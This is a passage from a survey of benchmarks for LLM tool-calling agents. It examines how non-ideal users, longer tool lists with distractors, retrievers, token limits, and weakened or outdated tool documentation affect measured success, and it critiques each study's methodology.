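Yang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Ideal Instruction*, tested newer models on a wider range of difficult behavior. Their benchmark, RUT-Bench, has 234 tasks in simulated services such as healthcare, finance and travel. A language model wrote a cooperative version of each user's messages and then rewrote it in six ways, which gives 1,638 test items. Nineteen models attempted them, and GPT-5.4 had the highest overall success rate, 37.3%. The two best models solved:

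| User's behavior | GPT-5.4 | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperative | 44.0% | 44.9% |
| Interrupts with a side goal | 41.5% | 37.2% |
| Sets contradictory conditions | 40.2% | 35.5% |
| Adds irrelevant information | 38.5% | 37.6% |
| Is impatient or hostile | 37.2% | 38.9% |
| Mentions options that don't exist | 35.5% | 32.1% |
| Leaves out details | 24.8% | 28.6% |

Leaving out details reduced performance by far the most. Compared with the cooperative user, GPT-5.4 solved 45 fewer tasks when the user left out details and six fewer when the user interrupted with a side goal.

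All seven versions of a task have the same correct outcome, even where the right response should arguably change. Yang and colleagues call the side goals "goal switching", but the user still wants the original task done, so this tests resistance to distraction rather than the ability to follow a change of mind. Under their instructions, contradictions should require clarification instead of blind execution. But the user's messages are fixed in advance, so the user can't respond to the agent's question. An agent that stops to ask may fail, while one that ignores the contradiction may pass.

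The same problem makes the large drop for missing details difficult to interpret. Yang and colleagues argue that models are too cautious and ask the user for clarification when they should work out the answer themselves. The criticism is fair if the agent could have found the detail earlier in the conversation or with a tool, and a language model did check the dialogues for this. However, the rewriting instructions also allowed the removal of details that the agent could recover only by asking. In those cases, the grader penalizes asking for clarification, which NoisyToolBench rewards.

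Strict grading also partly explains the low scores with cooperative users. An agent must make all the essential calls in an acceptable order and reach the right final state. The most common failure was a wrong sequence of calls, a category that can include using an equivalent lookup tool that the grader doesn't accept.

### Do simulated users make realistic mistakes?

Reasonable evidence suggests that leaving out information is the most common mistake. It accounted for 56% of the flawed requests from NoisyToolBench's volunteers. It was also the most frequent problem when Yang and colleagues had GPT-5.4 label 1,000 real conversations from WildChat, a collection of chatbot logs. In HammerBench's logs of real users, 76% of queries had fewer than ten tokens, which leaves little room for detail. A benchmark made by paraphrasing complete requests will contain few requests like these.

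None of these sources is ideal for estimating how often each mistake happens. The volunteers could see the tools' descriptions, so they probably left out less than ordinary users would. The WildChat users were talking to a chatbot and may not have been asking it to use tools, and a model's labels can be wrong.

Language models also don't imitate human carelessness very well. Zhou and colleagues used an older model, GPT-4o-mini, to write typos because stronger models tended to correct the text or refuse. Some results look exaggerated. One request begins "Fidn a Lndscape Architect who is experinced 5 yers", although the instructions asked for only two to four typos. People typing on a phone with autocorrect may make fewer obvious misspellings and more errors that produce a different real word, which are harder to notice. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that their generated messages may miss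 the hesitations and unpredictability of real conversation.

Even realistic mistakes can make the overall score misleading if they are too common in the test. Six of the seven versions of each RUT-Bench task have a non-ideal user, compared with only 22.6% of the WildChat conversations. If non-ideal users were as common in the test as in WildChat, with the six behaviors equally common, GPT-5.4's overall score would be about 42% instead of 37%. Even if all those users left out details, it would still be about 40%.

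## Adding tools to the list

The calendar assistant has only `find_event` and `update_event`. A company's assistant may have hundreds of tools for email, travel, payroll and other tasks. A benchmark can imitate this by adding tools that the task doesn't need.

### What a longer list changes

Suppose a researcher adds 126 tools to the calendar assistant's original two. The model must now choose among 128 tools and read much more documentation before it acts. *The 99% Success Paradox* (2026) cites an Anthropic example in which 58 tools took up about 55,000 tokens. Some of the new tools may also be near-duplicates, such as an `update_shared_event` that only works on a team calendar. If the score falls, the cause could be the number of tools, the length of the documentation or the similarity between tools.

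The added tools largely determine what the test measures. Random tools, such as one for payroll, mostly make the context longer, while related ones, such as `update_reminder`, test whether the model reads the documentation closely. If two tools are both called `update_event` but take different parameters, the model can't tell them apart by name. Unreliable tools look right but fail or return wrong data, so the model has to notice the problem and find another way to do the task.

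*SLCA-GRPO* (2026), a paper on training models to call tools, describes a good way to isolate the effect of adding tools that resemble the right ones. It pads each task's list to 20, 50, 100 or 150 tools, always keeping the needed ones. One version adds random tools from a pool of 1,568, and the other adds those most similar to the needed tools. Comparing the two versions at the same list size shows the effect of similarity, although the number of tools and the length of the text still increase together.

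When the catalogue is large, the harness may use a retriever (a search program) to pick a shortlist of tools to show the model. A task can then fail because the retriever left out the needed tool (a retrieval failure) or because the model saw the tool and chose another (a selection failure). A single success rate does not show which failure occurred. *ToolMenuBench* (2026) separately records whether the right tool was visible, whether the model selected it and whether the agent completed the task.

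### How a token limit can look like confusion

*ToolBottleneckBench* (Xu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) varies the number of visible tools in 36 families of synthetic office tasks, such as deciding whether to escalate an overdue case. Within each family, the request, facts and correct decision stay fixed while a program changes one of four things at a time: the size of the catalogue, the number of tools shown, the number of calls needed or the format of the returned records. The researchers tested 21 configurations from seven organizations, each consisting of a model, the provider that serves it and the harness settings.

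The list shown to the model has 8, 32 or 128 tools and always includes the ones the task needs. The added tools closely resemble these but cover a different workspace, region or collection. The request specifies the right combination, and the system prompt tells the model to use only tools that match it exactly. The researchers called the added tools 13,158 times, and no call returned a record. Most studies provide weaker evidence that their variants are solvable and have only one correct set of tools.

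Going from 8 to 128 tools lowered the success rate by 12.3 points on average (95% interval 9.9 to 14.6), while changing the number of calls or the record format had little effect on average. In the runs behind the 12.3-point figure, the harness cut the list down to the needed tools once the model had called one of them. A deployed harness couldn't do this, because the needed tools aren't known in advance. When the full list stayed visible throughout, the success rate fell by 17.5 points.

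These numbers may partly reflect a limit on response length, as well as confusion between similar tools. The harness limited each response to 1,024 tokens and ended the attempt if a response hit the limit. That is plenty for a tool call, since 99% of responses in successful attempts used no more than 476 tokens. On many services, however, reasoning counts towards the limit, and models may well reason for longer when they have 128 similar tools to compare. The share of attempts that hit the limit rose from 1.6% with 8 tools to 13.6% with 128. Of the 411 such attempts with 128 tools, 391 ended before the model had made any call.

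To test whether the limit caused the loss, Xu, Dong and colleagues reran the six configurations that hit it most often, with both the original limit and one sixteen times as high:

| Configuration | Long-list attempts that hit the 1,024 limit | Loss from the longer list, 1,024 limit | Loss from the longer list, 16,384 limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 | 69.8% | 61.8 points | 2.8 points |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 64.9% | 62.8 points | 2.1 points |
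| Qwen3.7 Flash | 51.4% | 46.5 points | 4.2 points |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 37.5% | 35.1 points | 3.8 points |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 31.9% | 29.5 points | 0.7-point gain |
| Qwen3.8 Flash | 30.6% | 26.4 points | 4.2 points |
| All six | | 43.7 points | 2.7 points |

With the higher limit, nearly all of the loss disappeared, and no configuration hit the limit in more than 1.4% of its long-list attempts. This is strong evidence that the lower limit caused most of the loss, because the models, tasks and tools were the same in both runs.

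In a separate test with a smaller increase, to a limit of 4,096 tokens, the average loss for GLM-5.3 Flash and Qwen3.8 Flash shrank only from 23.6 to 21.3 points. The two configurations still hit the new limit in 20% to 25% of their long-list attempts, so the small improvement doesn't show that the limit was unimportant.

The grader's labels didn't help identify the cause. The grader checks a list of requirements in order and records the first one that the attempt doesn't meet, and selecting the right tools comes near the top. It labelled 849 failures as "selection" failures, although the model hadn't picked a wrong tool in any of them. The model had made no calls in these attempts, and 838 of them had hit the response limit.

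### The losses that remain

The response limit doesn't explain every drop in score. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash lost 18.1 points with the longer list, but it hit the limit in only 0.7% of its attempts with that list. It may have had trouble choosing among similar tools, but the averages aren't enough to confirm this.

Keeping the full list visible also hurt some models that never hit the limit. With 128 tools, GPT-5.6 Luna gained 2.8 points when the harness shortened the list after the first useful call, but lost 16.7 points when the full list stayed visible. GPT-5.6 Terra lost 2.1 points with the shortened list and 11.1 with the full one. The test with the sixteenfold limit used only the shortened list, so its remaining loss of 2.7 points probably understates the loss for an agent that sees every tool at every step. The list hardly affected some of the strongest models. GPT-6.1 Sol lost nothing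 in either condition, and Claude Opus 5.5 lost nothing with the shortened list and gained 1.4 points with the full one.

Limits on a whole attempt can have the same effect as limits on a response. In another part of the benchmark, Xu, Dong and colleagues increased the number of calls that a task needs. The success rate fell from 85.0% at 14 calls to zero at 30. But 69 of the 80 attempts at 30 calls exceeded the budget of 128,000 tokens, so the drop may not reflect a sudden collapse in planning. On similar tasks, agents succeeded 96.6% of the time when a simple program made most of the calls for them, so tasks of this length were solvable within the budget. We don't know how many the models would have solved unaided with a larger budget.

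Hitting a limit doesn't prove that the limit caused the failure, because an agent that makes no progress will eventually hit any limit. Raising the limit until few attempts reach it, then measuring the drop in success again, would show whether it did. ToolSandbox, a benchmark with its own tasks and grader, provides a separate check. When Xu, Dong and colleagues gave 12 configurations all of its tools instead of a selected few, success fell by 2.9 points, with an interval that included zero, and each attempt used about 17,000 more tokens.

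### When the needed tool never reaches the model

For the catalogue test, Xu, Dong and colleagues registered up to 2,048 tools and had a retriever shortlist 16 for the model. One retriever matched words in the request against all the tools, and the other, a two-step router, first chose a service and then ranked its tools. With 2,048 tools, the shortlist included every needed tool 19.4% of the time with word matching and 77.8% of the time with the router.

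The model has no influence over which tools the retriever finds, and even a better model can't call a tool it never sees. As the catalogue grew from 32 to 2,048 tools, success fell by 79.6 points with simple word matching but by only 21.6 with the two-step router. When both retrievers found the needed tools, the router had a higher success rate in only one of the 21 configurations. Almost all of its advantage therefore came from finding the tools, so it would be wrong to report the 79.6-point drop as a weakness of the models.

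Shortlists also involve a trade-off. A longer one is more likely to include the right tool but gives the model more chances to choose a wrong one. Repantis, Gawde and colleagues (2026), in *How Many Tools Should an LLM Agent See?*, measured both effects by pooling 370 functions from BFCL. A word-matching retriever ranked the functions for each of 120 test requests, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 had to select exactly one from the shortlist:

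| Tools shown | Right tool on the shortlist | Right choice when it was there | Right choice overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 65.0% | 100% | 65.0% |
| 2.2 on average | 76.9% | 93.1% | 71.7% |
| 5 | 84.2% | 87.1% | 73.3% |

The middle row comes from a small program that learned to vary the length of the shortlist for each request. Repantis and colleagues emphasize that Claude chose better from shorter lists, but the five-tool list produced the most correct choices overall because it contained the right tool more often.

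The figures for right choices also exaggerate how much the extra tools confused Claude, because five-tool lists include the right tool for harder requests where one-tool lists leave it out. A fairer comparison uses only the 78 requests for which the retriever ranked the right tool first, so that even the one-tool list contained it. Claude chose correctly for all 78 with one tool, when it had no alternative, and for 74 (94.9%) with five.

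Some of the errors may be valid calls to a duplicate function. The pooled functions come from separate tasks and include `calc_area_triangle`, `calculate_triangle_area` and `calculate_area`, but the test accepts only one function per request. Pooling tools to lengthen a list therefore requires checking for such duplicates.

Repantis and colleagues also propose a measure of retrieval that penalizes long shortlists:

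BoR = log₂(P_obs / P_rand)

Here P_obs is how often the shortlist contains the right tool, and P_rand is how often a random shortlist of the same length would. With one right tool in a catalogue of N, a random shortlist of K tools contains it with probability K/N. A list of all 370 tools always includes the right one but scores zero, because a random list of 370 would include it too. The score helps identify a retriever that succeeds by returning almost everything, but it is a poor guide to the best list length. The one-tool list in the table scores 7.9 bits and the five-tool list 6.0, even though the five-tool list led to more correct choices.

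### Random and related tools

Even random tools can hurt small models. *Try, Check and Retry* (Chen, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) added random irrelevant tools to tasks from BFCL and a similar benchmark, ACEBench, until each list had 20 tools. Qwen2.5-1.5B's average score fell from 55.2% to 29.5%, while the larger Qwen2.5-7B's fell from 68.4% to 63.9%. By contrast, *SPRING-5* (2026), which measures how much faulty documentation adds to an agent's costs, found no change when up to nine unrelated tools accompanied the faulty one.

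Adding related tools does not always reduce performance much. The losses were small in Rabinovich and Anaby-Tavor's BFCL test and much larger in LongFuncEval, which used far longer catalogues. Since the models, tasks and list lengths all differ, we can't determine from these studies how much resemblance between tools matters.

*Towards Reliable Benchmarking* (Maekawa, Hassell and colleagues, 2025) introduces a more controlled test, FuncBenchGen. A program generates a set of functions with meaningless names such as `func_yep`, and the agent has to work out the value of a target variable. Functions need values that other functions return, so the agent must work out the order in which to call them. Because the program creates new functions for each test, a model can't have memorized them.

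The program then adds 10, 20 or 40 irrelevant functions, some connected to the needed functions and some not. A connected distractor accepts a value that one of the needed functions returns, so it looks like a possible next step. Connected distractors did the most harm to most models, as we would expect if resemblance matters more than the number of tools.

GPT-5 did better with disconnected distractors than with no distractors at all. Maekawa and colleagues suggest that the extra functions may have made it more careful. The difference could also be due to chance, because they generated new tasks for each condition instead of adding distractors to the same ones.

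Connected distractors do harm partly because models lose track of which values they have found. About 80% of GPT-5's faulty calls used a value it had not yet obtained. Its success rate on tasks that need five functions and have up to 40 connected distractors rose from 62.5% to 81.3% when each function's reply also repeated all the values found so far. This reminder added no new information and removed no tools, so choosing among the tools can't have been the only difficulty.

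FuncBenchGen also limits agents, to twice as many calls as the task needs. GPT-5's failed attempts at five-function tasks averaged 7.6 calls out of a possible 10, which suggests that the call limit wasn't the main cause of failure. Reasoning effort mattered more. At the lowest setting, GPT-5 solved more than half of the five-function tasks without distractors but fewer than 20% in every condition with distractors. Like the response limit in ToolBottleneckBench, a low reasoning setting can make added tools look much more harmful than they are for a model allowed to reason for longer.

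### ToolMATH and models that don't need tools

In *TOOLMATH*, Choi, Lee and colleagues (2026) built a larger set of graded distractors. They turned the worked solutions of school competition problems into 12,369 small Python tools and paired each of 7,699 problems with the tools needed to solve it. The distractors are tools from other problems at five levels of similarity, from random tools from a different branch of mathematics to tools whose descriptions share keywords with the right ones.

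The researchers add 5, 10, 20 or 50 distractor tools, and each longer list includes all the distractors from the shorter ones. The list of 10, for example, contains the five from the shortest list plus five more. If the score changes between sizes, the reason can't be a fresh draw of unusually easy or hard distractors. Other list-size tests could copy this simple precaution.

The results with five distractors from the same branch of mathematics were:

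| Model | Needed tools only | Needed tools plus distractors | Distractors only | Share of problems with a tool call, needed tools only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 99.2% | 99.2% | 99.0% | 3.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 99.2% | 99.0% | 98.9% | 5.4% |
| Claude 4.6 | 98.4% | 97.8% | 97.8% | 65.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 59.6% | 60.6% | 56.3% | 89.1% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 57.9% | 55.3% | 49.8% | 86.4% |

The top three models look almost perfectly robust, but they also solved about 98% to 99% of the problems when none of the right tools were available. GPT-5 hardly used tools. It can do the mathematics, and the extra tools didn't distract it, but its score is little evidence of whether it can pick the right tool from a long list. Testing tool selection requires tasks that the model can't solve without tools, such as looking up a booking. The researchers' harder set of 329 problems comes closer to this, since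 removing the right tools lowers scores more there.

The weaker models do rely on tools, and their results suggest that the length of the list matters little in this range. In the detailed scores, GPT-4o-mini did about as well with 50 distractors as with five. Choi and colleagues conclude that very similar distractors reduce performance more on problems that need many steps. This is plausible, but the printed scores for the longest problems differ by multiples of one seventh, so they seem to come from only about seven problems per condition.

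They also took the problems each model solved with only the needed tools and report how many it still solved after they added distractors. GPT-4o-mini still solved about 90%. This measure leaves out problems a model solved only when distractors were present, so some of the missing 10% is probably ordinary variation between runs.

### Unreliable tools

In *PlanBench-XL* (Liu, Lin and colleagues, 2026), the added tools can mislead the agent. The benchmark has 327 retail tasks and a catalogue of 1,665 tools. The agent never sees the full catalogue. It sends a retriever a description of what it needs, gets back up to 30 tools at a time, and can search again at any point. Every task needs at least five different tool calls. Some tools in the ordinary version are unreliable, but their documentation includes a warning.

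In the harder version, the retriever replaces some of the useful tools without warning. If the agent needs `get_refund_status`, it may instead receive a tool that returns an error, a tool that returns a nonsensical status such as "tuna", or `get_order_status`, a related but different tool. There is always at least one way to reach the answer, so every task can still be solved in principle.

GPT-5.4 solved 51.9% of the tasks in the ordinary version, about 30% when only one route remained, and 11.4% when that route was the longest one. Much of the drop from 30% to 11.4% is probably due to the number of steps rather than unreliable tools, since both figures involve a single open route and longer tasks were also harder in the ordinary version. The drop from 51.9% to about 30% is a better estimate of the effect of the replacements, though some of those tasks also became longer.

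Tools that silently returned useless data did the most harm of the three kinds. Agents sometimes passed the bad value on to the next tool, whereas an error message at least showed that something had gone wrong.

In failed runs of the ordinary version, 78.0% of the calls that made no progress came after the agent had already found a tool that would have helped, so the retriever wasn't the main problem. Agents also favored tools from their latest searches, although the useful one had often appeared earlier. These are selection failures because the right tool was available, but it might have been one of a hundred or more that the agent had seen. The researchers could identify it because they knew every valid route.

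These losses are harder to attribute to token and turn limits than the losses in ToolBottleneckBench. Agents had 8,192 tokens per response and 100 turns, and GPT-5.4 used 23 turns on average in the ordinary version. When agents were told to keep exploring after a wrong answer, up to five times per task, most models gained less than five points. GPT-5.4-Mini solved 3.1% of the tasks, but 51.7% of its tool calls were invalid, so it may have struggled more with the call format than with the size of the catalogue.

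### Catalogues that grow

Real tool catalogues grow as developers add features, and the new tools are usually meant to be useful. *EVOHARNESSBENCH* (Ke, Patil and colleagues, 2026) imitates this by releasing 520 tools in stages, starting with the most widely needed. Each task is introduced at the first stage where all its tools are available, and agents attempt it again at later stages with a longer list. Performance on the earlier tasks fell by 12.1% as the list grew, even though the tools needed for them were still available.

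On 454 tasks in simulated business software, GPT-5 succeeded more often with the full list of tools (30.2%) than with only the tools marked as necessary for each task (26.0%). It used almost three times as many tokens with the full list (75.8 million against 27.2 million).

The two results use different baselines, so they may not conflict. The list of necessary tools may leave out some that help an agent look things up, check its work or recover from a mistake. A somewhat longer list would then help, though a much longer one could still do harm. If so, the shortest possible list is a poor choice for the seed task, because adding tools would make the task easier in some ways and harder in others.

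*EarthVerse* (2026), a benchmark for scientific agents, shows another way useful tools can cause trouble. Going from six general tools to a catalogue of 170 lowered scores by 9.8 points, though the decline wasn't steady. The added tools offered other valid ways to analyze the data, with different assumptions about units or averaging, and agents sometimes combined results that weren't comparable, a problem that trimming the documentation to save tokens wouldn't solve.

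Even one extra tool can change a model's behavior. In *When Tools Get in the Way* (2026), models given a related but unnecessary tool often failed to answer questions that they could answer without it. A one-sentence instruction about the tool's scope raised the share of questions answered by up to 45.6 percentage points, but models also skipped the tool in some cases where they needed it. A large part of the effect therefore depends on the prompt, and a longer tool list can't explain it because only one tool was added.

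### Which list a deployed agent sees

Whether a list of 128 tools is realistic depends on the harness. Some deployed agents load every tool at the start, as in Anthropic's example with 58 tools. The relevant test for such an agent keeps the full list visible throughout and uses the token limits its developer would set. If those limits are low, users would encounter the resulting failures too.

An agent with a retriever may see only a handful of tools. Showing it 128 would exaggerate the difficulty of selection, while always including the right tool would hide retrieval failures. Nor can we assume that a shortlist is an improvement. Chen, Zhong and colleagues compared showing all 20 tools with showing only the top results from a word-matching retriever:

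| Model | Original list | All 20 tools | Retriever's top results from the 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 55.2% | 29.5% | 45.3% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 59.0% | 45.0% | 46.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 68.4% | 63.9% | 54.3% |

The retriever helped the smallest model, which performed poorly with 20 tools, but lowered the largest model's score by almost ten points. The largest model could usually find the right tool in the full list, so the retriever hurt it more by leaving that tool out.

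Even with better retrieval, a shorter tool list doesn't always help stronger models. *TRACER* (2026) tests a method that shows a model five of 128 tools at each step. The method raised GPT-5.4's accuracy at choosing the next tool by 4.7 points over the full list, but made almost no difference for Grok-4. On τ³-bench's banking tasks, both models did better with the full list. These tests supply the correct earlier steps, so they don't show whether an agent would recover from a bad shortlist.

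Filtering can also rely on past requests, which a new deployment lacks. In *Self-Evolving Agents via Likelihood-Guided Tool-Space Optimization* (2026), Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy fell from 67.7% with 15 tools to 50.8% with 120, and a filtered list of 43 tools raised it to 59.8%. But the method had chosen those tools using 400 earlier requests from the same ten families of tasks. A company with stable, repetitive requests could do the same, but if its users keep asking for new things, the filter might remove tools they later need.

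For agents with retrievers, the most useful design is probably to run each task twice, once with the developer's retriever alone and once with the needed tools added to the shortlist it returns. The difference between the two scores estimates how much retrieval failures lower the score. Any failures in the second run can't be due to a missing tool. Logging every attempt that hits a limit helps separate poor choices from responses that ended too soon.

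## Weakening and changing tool documentation

An agent usually knows a tool only through its documentation, so a researcher can make a task harder without changing the request, the data or the tool list. "Weaker documentation" covers at least four kinds of change, and they leave the agent with very different amounts of information. The calendar assistant's `update_event` tool can illustrate each one:

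| Change | Example | How the agent can recover | What a failure suggests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removing information | The date format is missing | Copy the format from a search result or an error message | Fragility if either one shows the format, otherwise an impossible task |
| Rewording | "Moves an event" becomes "Changes when an existing entry takes place" | Nothing is missing | Fragility, or a rewording that changed the meaning |
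| Uninformative names | `update_event` becomes `tool_7` | Read the description | Fragility, unless the description is missing too |
| Wrong or outdated text | The documentation lists `start`, but the tool now expects `start_time` | Read the error message | Poor recovery if the message names the new parameter, otherwise possibly an impossible task |

Wrong documentation is most dangerous when it causes no error. If the documentation for `update_event` wrongly put the month first, an agent that meant 11 December would move the appointment to 12 November, and the tool would report success. Looking the event up again wouldn't reveal the mistake, because the calendar would show the date as the agent wrote it. The only clue would be the date format in the first search result.

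A trial call is a reasonable way to learn how a tool works if the agent can undo the action, but not if the tool sends money or email. The grading method also matters, because an agent whose first call fails can still pass if the grader compares final states, but not if it checks only the first call.

### Removing details

Lu, Holleis and colleagues (2024), in *ToolSandbox*, tested several kinds of weaker documentation on the same phone tasks, such as texting a contact when the cellular service is off. The benchmark has 1,032 scenarios, apparently 129 seeds in eight versions each. Four versions vary the number of distractor tools. The other four have three distractors and one of these changes:

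- **Tool names:** `send_message` becomes `messages_0`, but its description stays.
- **Tool descriptions:** the summary "Send a message to a phone number" disappears, but the name and the notes on parameters stay.
- **Parameter descriptions:** these disappear, but the agent can infer them from the parameter names or from trial and error.
- **Parameter types:** these disappear, but a call with the wrong type returns an error that names the right one.

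Each change leaves the agent another way to find the missing fact, so the tasks should still be solvable. The score, out of 100, measures how closely the agent's actions match a list of necessary steps, and it gives partial credit. The right baseline is the version with three distractors and full documentation:

| Model | Full documentation | Uninformative tool names | No tool descriptions | No parameter descriptions | No parameter types |
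|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 75.0 | 72.4 | 69.3 | 73.0 | 71.9 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 68.6 | 70.8 | 71.5 | 65.8 | 71.1 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 63.1 | 62.2 | 60.5 | 58.7 | 54.4 |
| GPT-4 | 62.5 | 69.7 | 64.4 | 58.1 | 63.5 |
| Average of the seven best models | 64.8 | 65.6 | 63.7 | 62.8 | 64.5 |

Lu and colleagues conclude that robustness varies by model. GPT-4o seems to depend on tool descriptions, GPT-4 on parameter descriptions and Gemini on types. But GPT-4 gained 7.2 points when the tool names became less informative, almost as much as Gemini lost without types. Such a large gain from worse names is probably mostly chance, and some of the losses may be too. On average, no change lowered the score by more than about two points.

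About a fifth of the scenarios also withhold a tool that the task needs, and the agent scores well on these if it doesn't make up a call. Mistral 7B, one of the weakest models overall, scored 76.8 on them. If weaker documentation discouraged a model from calling tools, it could therefore raise the model's score on these scenarios, which would hide some of the harm to its performance on the others.

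### Meaningless and misleading names

An earlier benchmark concentrated on names. Ye, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *RoTBench*, started with 105 requests and damaged the names of tools and parameters at several levels, while keeping the descriptions. GPT-4 and three university students chose the right tool this often:

| Level | Names | GPT-4 | Students |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | Unchanged | 80.0% | 88.6% |
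| Slight | Some characters added, dropped or replaced | 77.1% | 88.6% |
| Medium | Some names reversed or replaced with random strings | 84.3% | 88.6% |
| Heavy | Tool names swapped, or parameters swapped and added | 60.0% | 85.7% |
| Union | Damage to both tools and parameters | 58.1% | 85.7% |

The students' scores barely changed, so the descriptions evidently contained enough information to find the right tool.

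Surprisingly, replacing tool names with random strings did not lower GPT-4's score, while swapping the names lowered it by 20 points. Part of the reason is that, by design, the medium level renames the needed tool in only about a quarter of its tests, while the heavy level swaps the tool names in half of them. But if a random name did as much harm as a swapped one, the medium score would have fallen by about ten points. Instead, it rose by four.

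The more likely explanation is that a random name makes the model rely on the description, while a swapped name gives it a plausible wrong answer. Ye and colleagues argue that models rely mainly on names rather than the rest of the documentation. Their results suggest that GPT-4 could use the descriptions but followed the names when the two conflicted. Swapping names is therefore closer to writing false documentation than to removing information.

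GPT-4's errors at the slight level are less worrying. When a tool's name was `predOict_aTge`, the GPT models tended to write `predict_age`, which the grader rejected. Such corrections caused 29% of GPT-4's wrong tool choices at this level. Counting them as correct would raise its score from 77.1% to about 84%, above its clean score. In a working system, the agent would probably get an error for the unknown name and could try again, but the main test scores only one attempt.

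These results are for GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and four small open models, all several generations old. Newer models seem to cope well when documentation and tools change together. When Rabanser and colleagues renamed fields and parameters and changed formats in τ-bench, most agents kept their full accuracy. Zhou and colleagues found that rewording tool documentation made little difference.

### Documentation that no longer matches the tool

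*Learning Evolving Tools for Large Language Models* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) covers a case where the tools change but their documentation doesn't. In its benchmark, ToolQA-D, the agent answers questions about data such as flights, Airbnb listings and a personal agenda. The agent's prompt describes an old set of tools, while the server runs a new set with different names, parameters and response formats. If the agent calls an old tool, the error message names its replacement, so the agent can recover.

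The table gives average accuracy over seven datasets. The outdated condition uses a set of changes that the two trained Llama models had not encountered in training:

| Model | Easy, matching | Easy, outdated | Hard, matching | Hard, outdated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 65.2% | 60.2% | 45.3% | 32.1% |
| GPT-4o | 59.0% | 56.0% | 36.2% | 24.4% |
| GPT-4 | 57.7% | 40.3% | 31.1% | 23.2% |
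| Llama 3 8B, trained on the old tools | 70.2% | 20.4% | 29.5% | 9.0% |
| Llama 3 8B, trained on changed tools | 66.7% | 61.6% | 30.3% | 28.3% |

The Llama model trained on the old tools beat Claude on the easy questions when nothing had changed, but it lost 50 points when the tools changed, so its high original score depended heavily on a familiar interface. The same base model did much better after training with a prompt that was already out of date, which suggests that models can learn to recover from the errors an outdated prompt causes.

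Many of the commercial models' scores on individual datasets are multiples of 4%, which suggests that the models often answered only 25 questions per dataset. The small losses for Claude and GPT-4o on easy questions could therefore be due to chance, while their losses of about 12 to 13 points on hard questions are more convincing.

In a further test with Llama models, Chen and colleagues found that changing parameters hurt performance more than changing tool names, and changing the response format had little effect. They suggest that a model easily overlooks a small change to a parameter when the tool's name stays the same.

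Outdated copies of documentation should now be less common. Anthropic introduced the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for connecting AI applications to tools, in late 2024, according to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026). An MCP server is a program that offers tools to agents. *From Tool Orchestration to Code Execution* (2026) explains that the server also supplies each tool's name, description and input schema. An agent that connects to the server should therefore get the current documentation. But the descriptions can still be wrong, and the tools can change from one day to the next.

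### How real servers change

These older tests mostly used invented changes. Liu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *MCPEvol-Bench*, began by studying how MCP servers change in practice. They checked 1,869 remotely hosted servers every week for three months, and the share that worked fell from 72.7% to 52.0%. They also compared 9,273 published versions of 515 servers. By the latest versions, developers had modified 32.5% of the initial tools and removed another 22.1%. Servers also tended to gain tools, parameters and longer descriptions.

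The researchers turned the common changes into 11 "mutation operators":

| Level | Operators |
|---|---|
| Tool | Add a tool; replace one; remove one and move its essential function to another; add one and revise related descriptions |
| Parameter | Add optional parameters; change types or constraints; remove redundant parameters; add or remove parameters and update the tool's description |
| Description | Rewrite the tool's description; rewrite the parameters' descriptions; rewrite both |

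The benchmark applies these operators to 123 real servers with 1,272 tools. Claude Opus 4.5 acts as the developer. In each round, it selects an operator and rewrites the server's source code, while trying to keep the existing functions working. Another model then writes tests for the changed tools. Agents attempt 201 tasks on the original servers and on the versions after three and five rounds of changes.

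Twelve models took part, and a judge model graded how well they fulfilled each task on a scale from 1 to 10. Six of the results:

| Model | Original | Three rounds | Five rounds | Relative change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 7.23 | 6.74 | 6.24 | −13.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 7.22 | 6.61 | 6.18 | −14.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 7.15 | 6.93 | 6.77 | −5.3% |
| GPT-5.1 | 6.28 | 5.94 | 5.32 | −15.3% |
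| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 5.73 | 5.20 | 4.96 | −13.4% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 5.05 | 5.19 | 5.16 | +2.2% |

GPT-5.4's 13.7% drop is a loss of about one point on the judge's scale, not a 13.7% increase in failed tasks. The losses for GPT-5.4 and Sonnet are large compared with the variation between repeated evaluations, but Opus's loss of 0.38 points could plausibly be due to chance.

One task shows how a harmless-looking edit can cause a failure. A user asks the agent to find morning high-speed trains from Beijing to Shanghai next Wednesday and add them to a travel list. The original `get-tickets` tool accepts a station's name or code as the departure point. The agent called it directly, got all the trains between the two cities and received full marks. The changed version adds price filters and a note that another tool, `get-station-code-of-citys`, can look up the code. With this version, the agent looked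 up the codes first and then searched only between two stations, which lowered its grade to 5.

The new note is true, and the agent could presumably still have made the original call, so the failure is good evidence of fragility. It is only one example, though.

Liu, Hu and colleagues attribute the overall losses to agents failing to adapt when changes to the servers disrupt workflows that used to be stable. But in the main test, each run appears to start fresh with the current documentation, so the agent would have no memory of the earlier version and no established workflow to disrupt.

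The tasks may suit the original servers better, because a model wrote them for those servers and the researchers kept only tasks that looked solvable with those tools. Any other version of the servers, better or worse, would then start at a disadvantage. The tests of the changed tools also don't show that each of the 201 tasks can still be completed.

The results with real version histories are inconclusive. On 86 tasks, GPT-5.4 scored 7.56 with current servers and 6.63 with historical versions, a relative drop of 12.3%. Sonnet's score dropped by 11.7% and Opus's by 4.1%. The researchers present this as confirmation that real updates cause the same problem, but the older servers may have been worse, or may have lacked something that the tasks needed.

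The effects of individual operators are also uncertain. Adding tools and rewriting tool descriptions seemed to lower the grade the most, by 0.8 to 1.0 points, while removing redundant parameters made almost no difference. However, a server could undergo several changes, and the researchers divided the effect evenly among them. A fairer test would apply one operator at a time to the same servers.

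### Keeping a changed environment consistent

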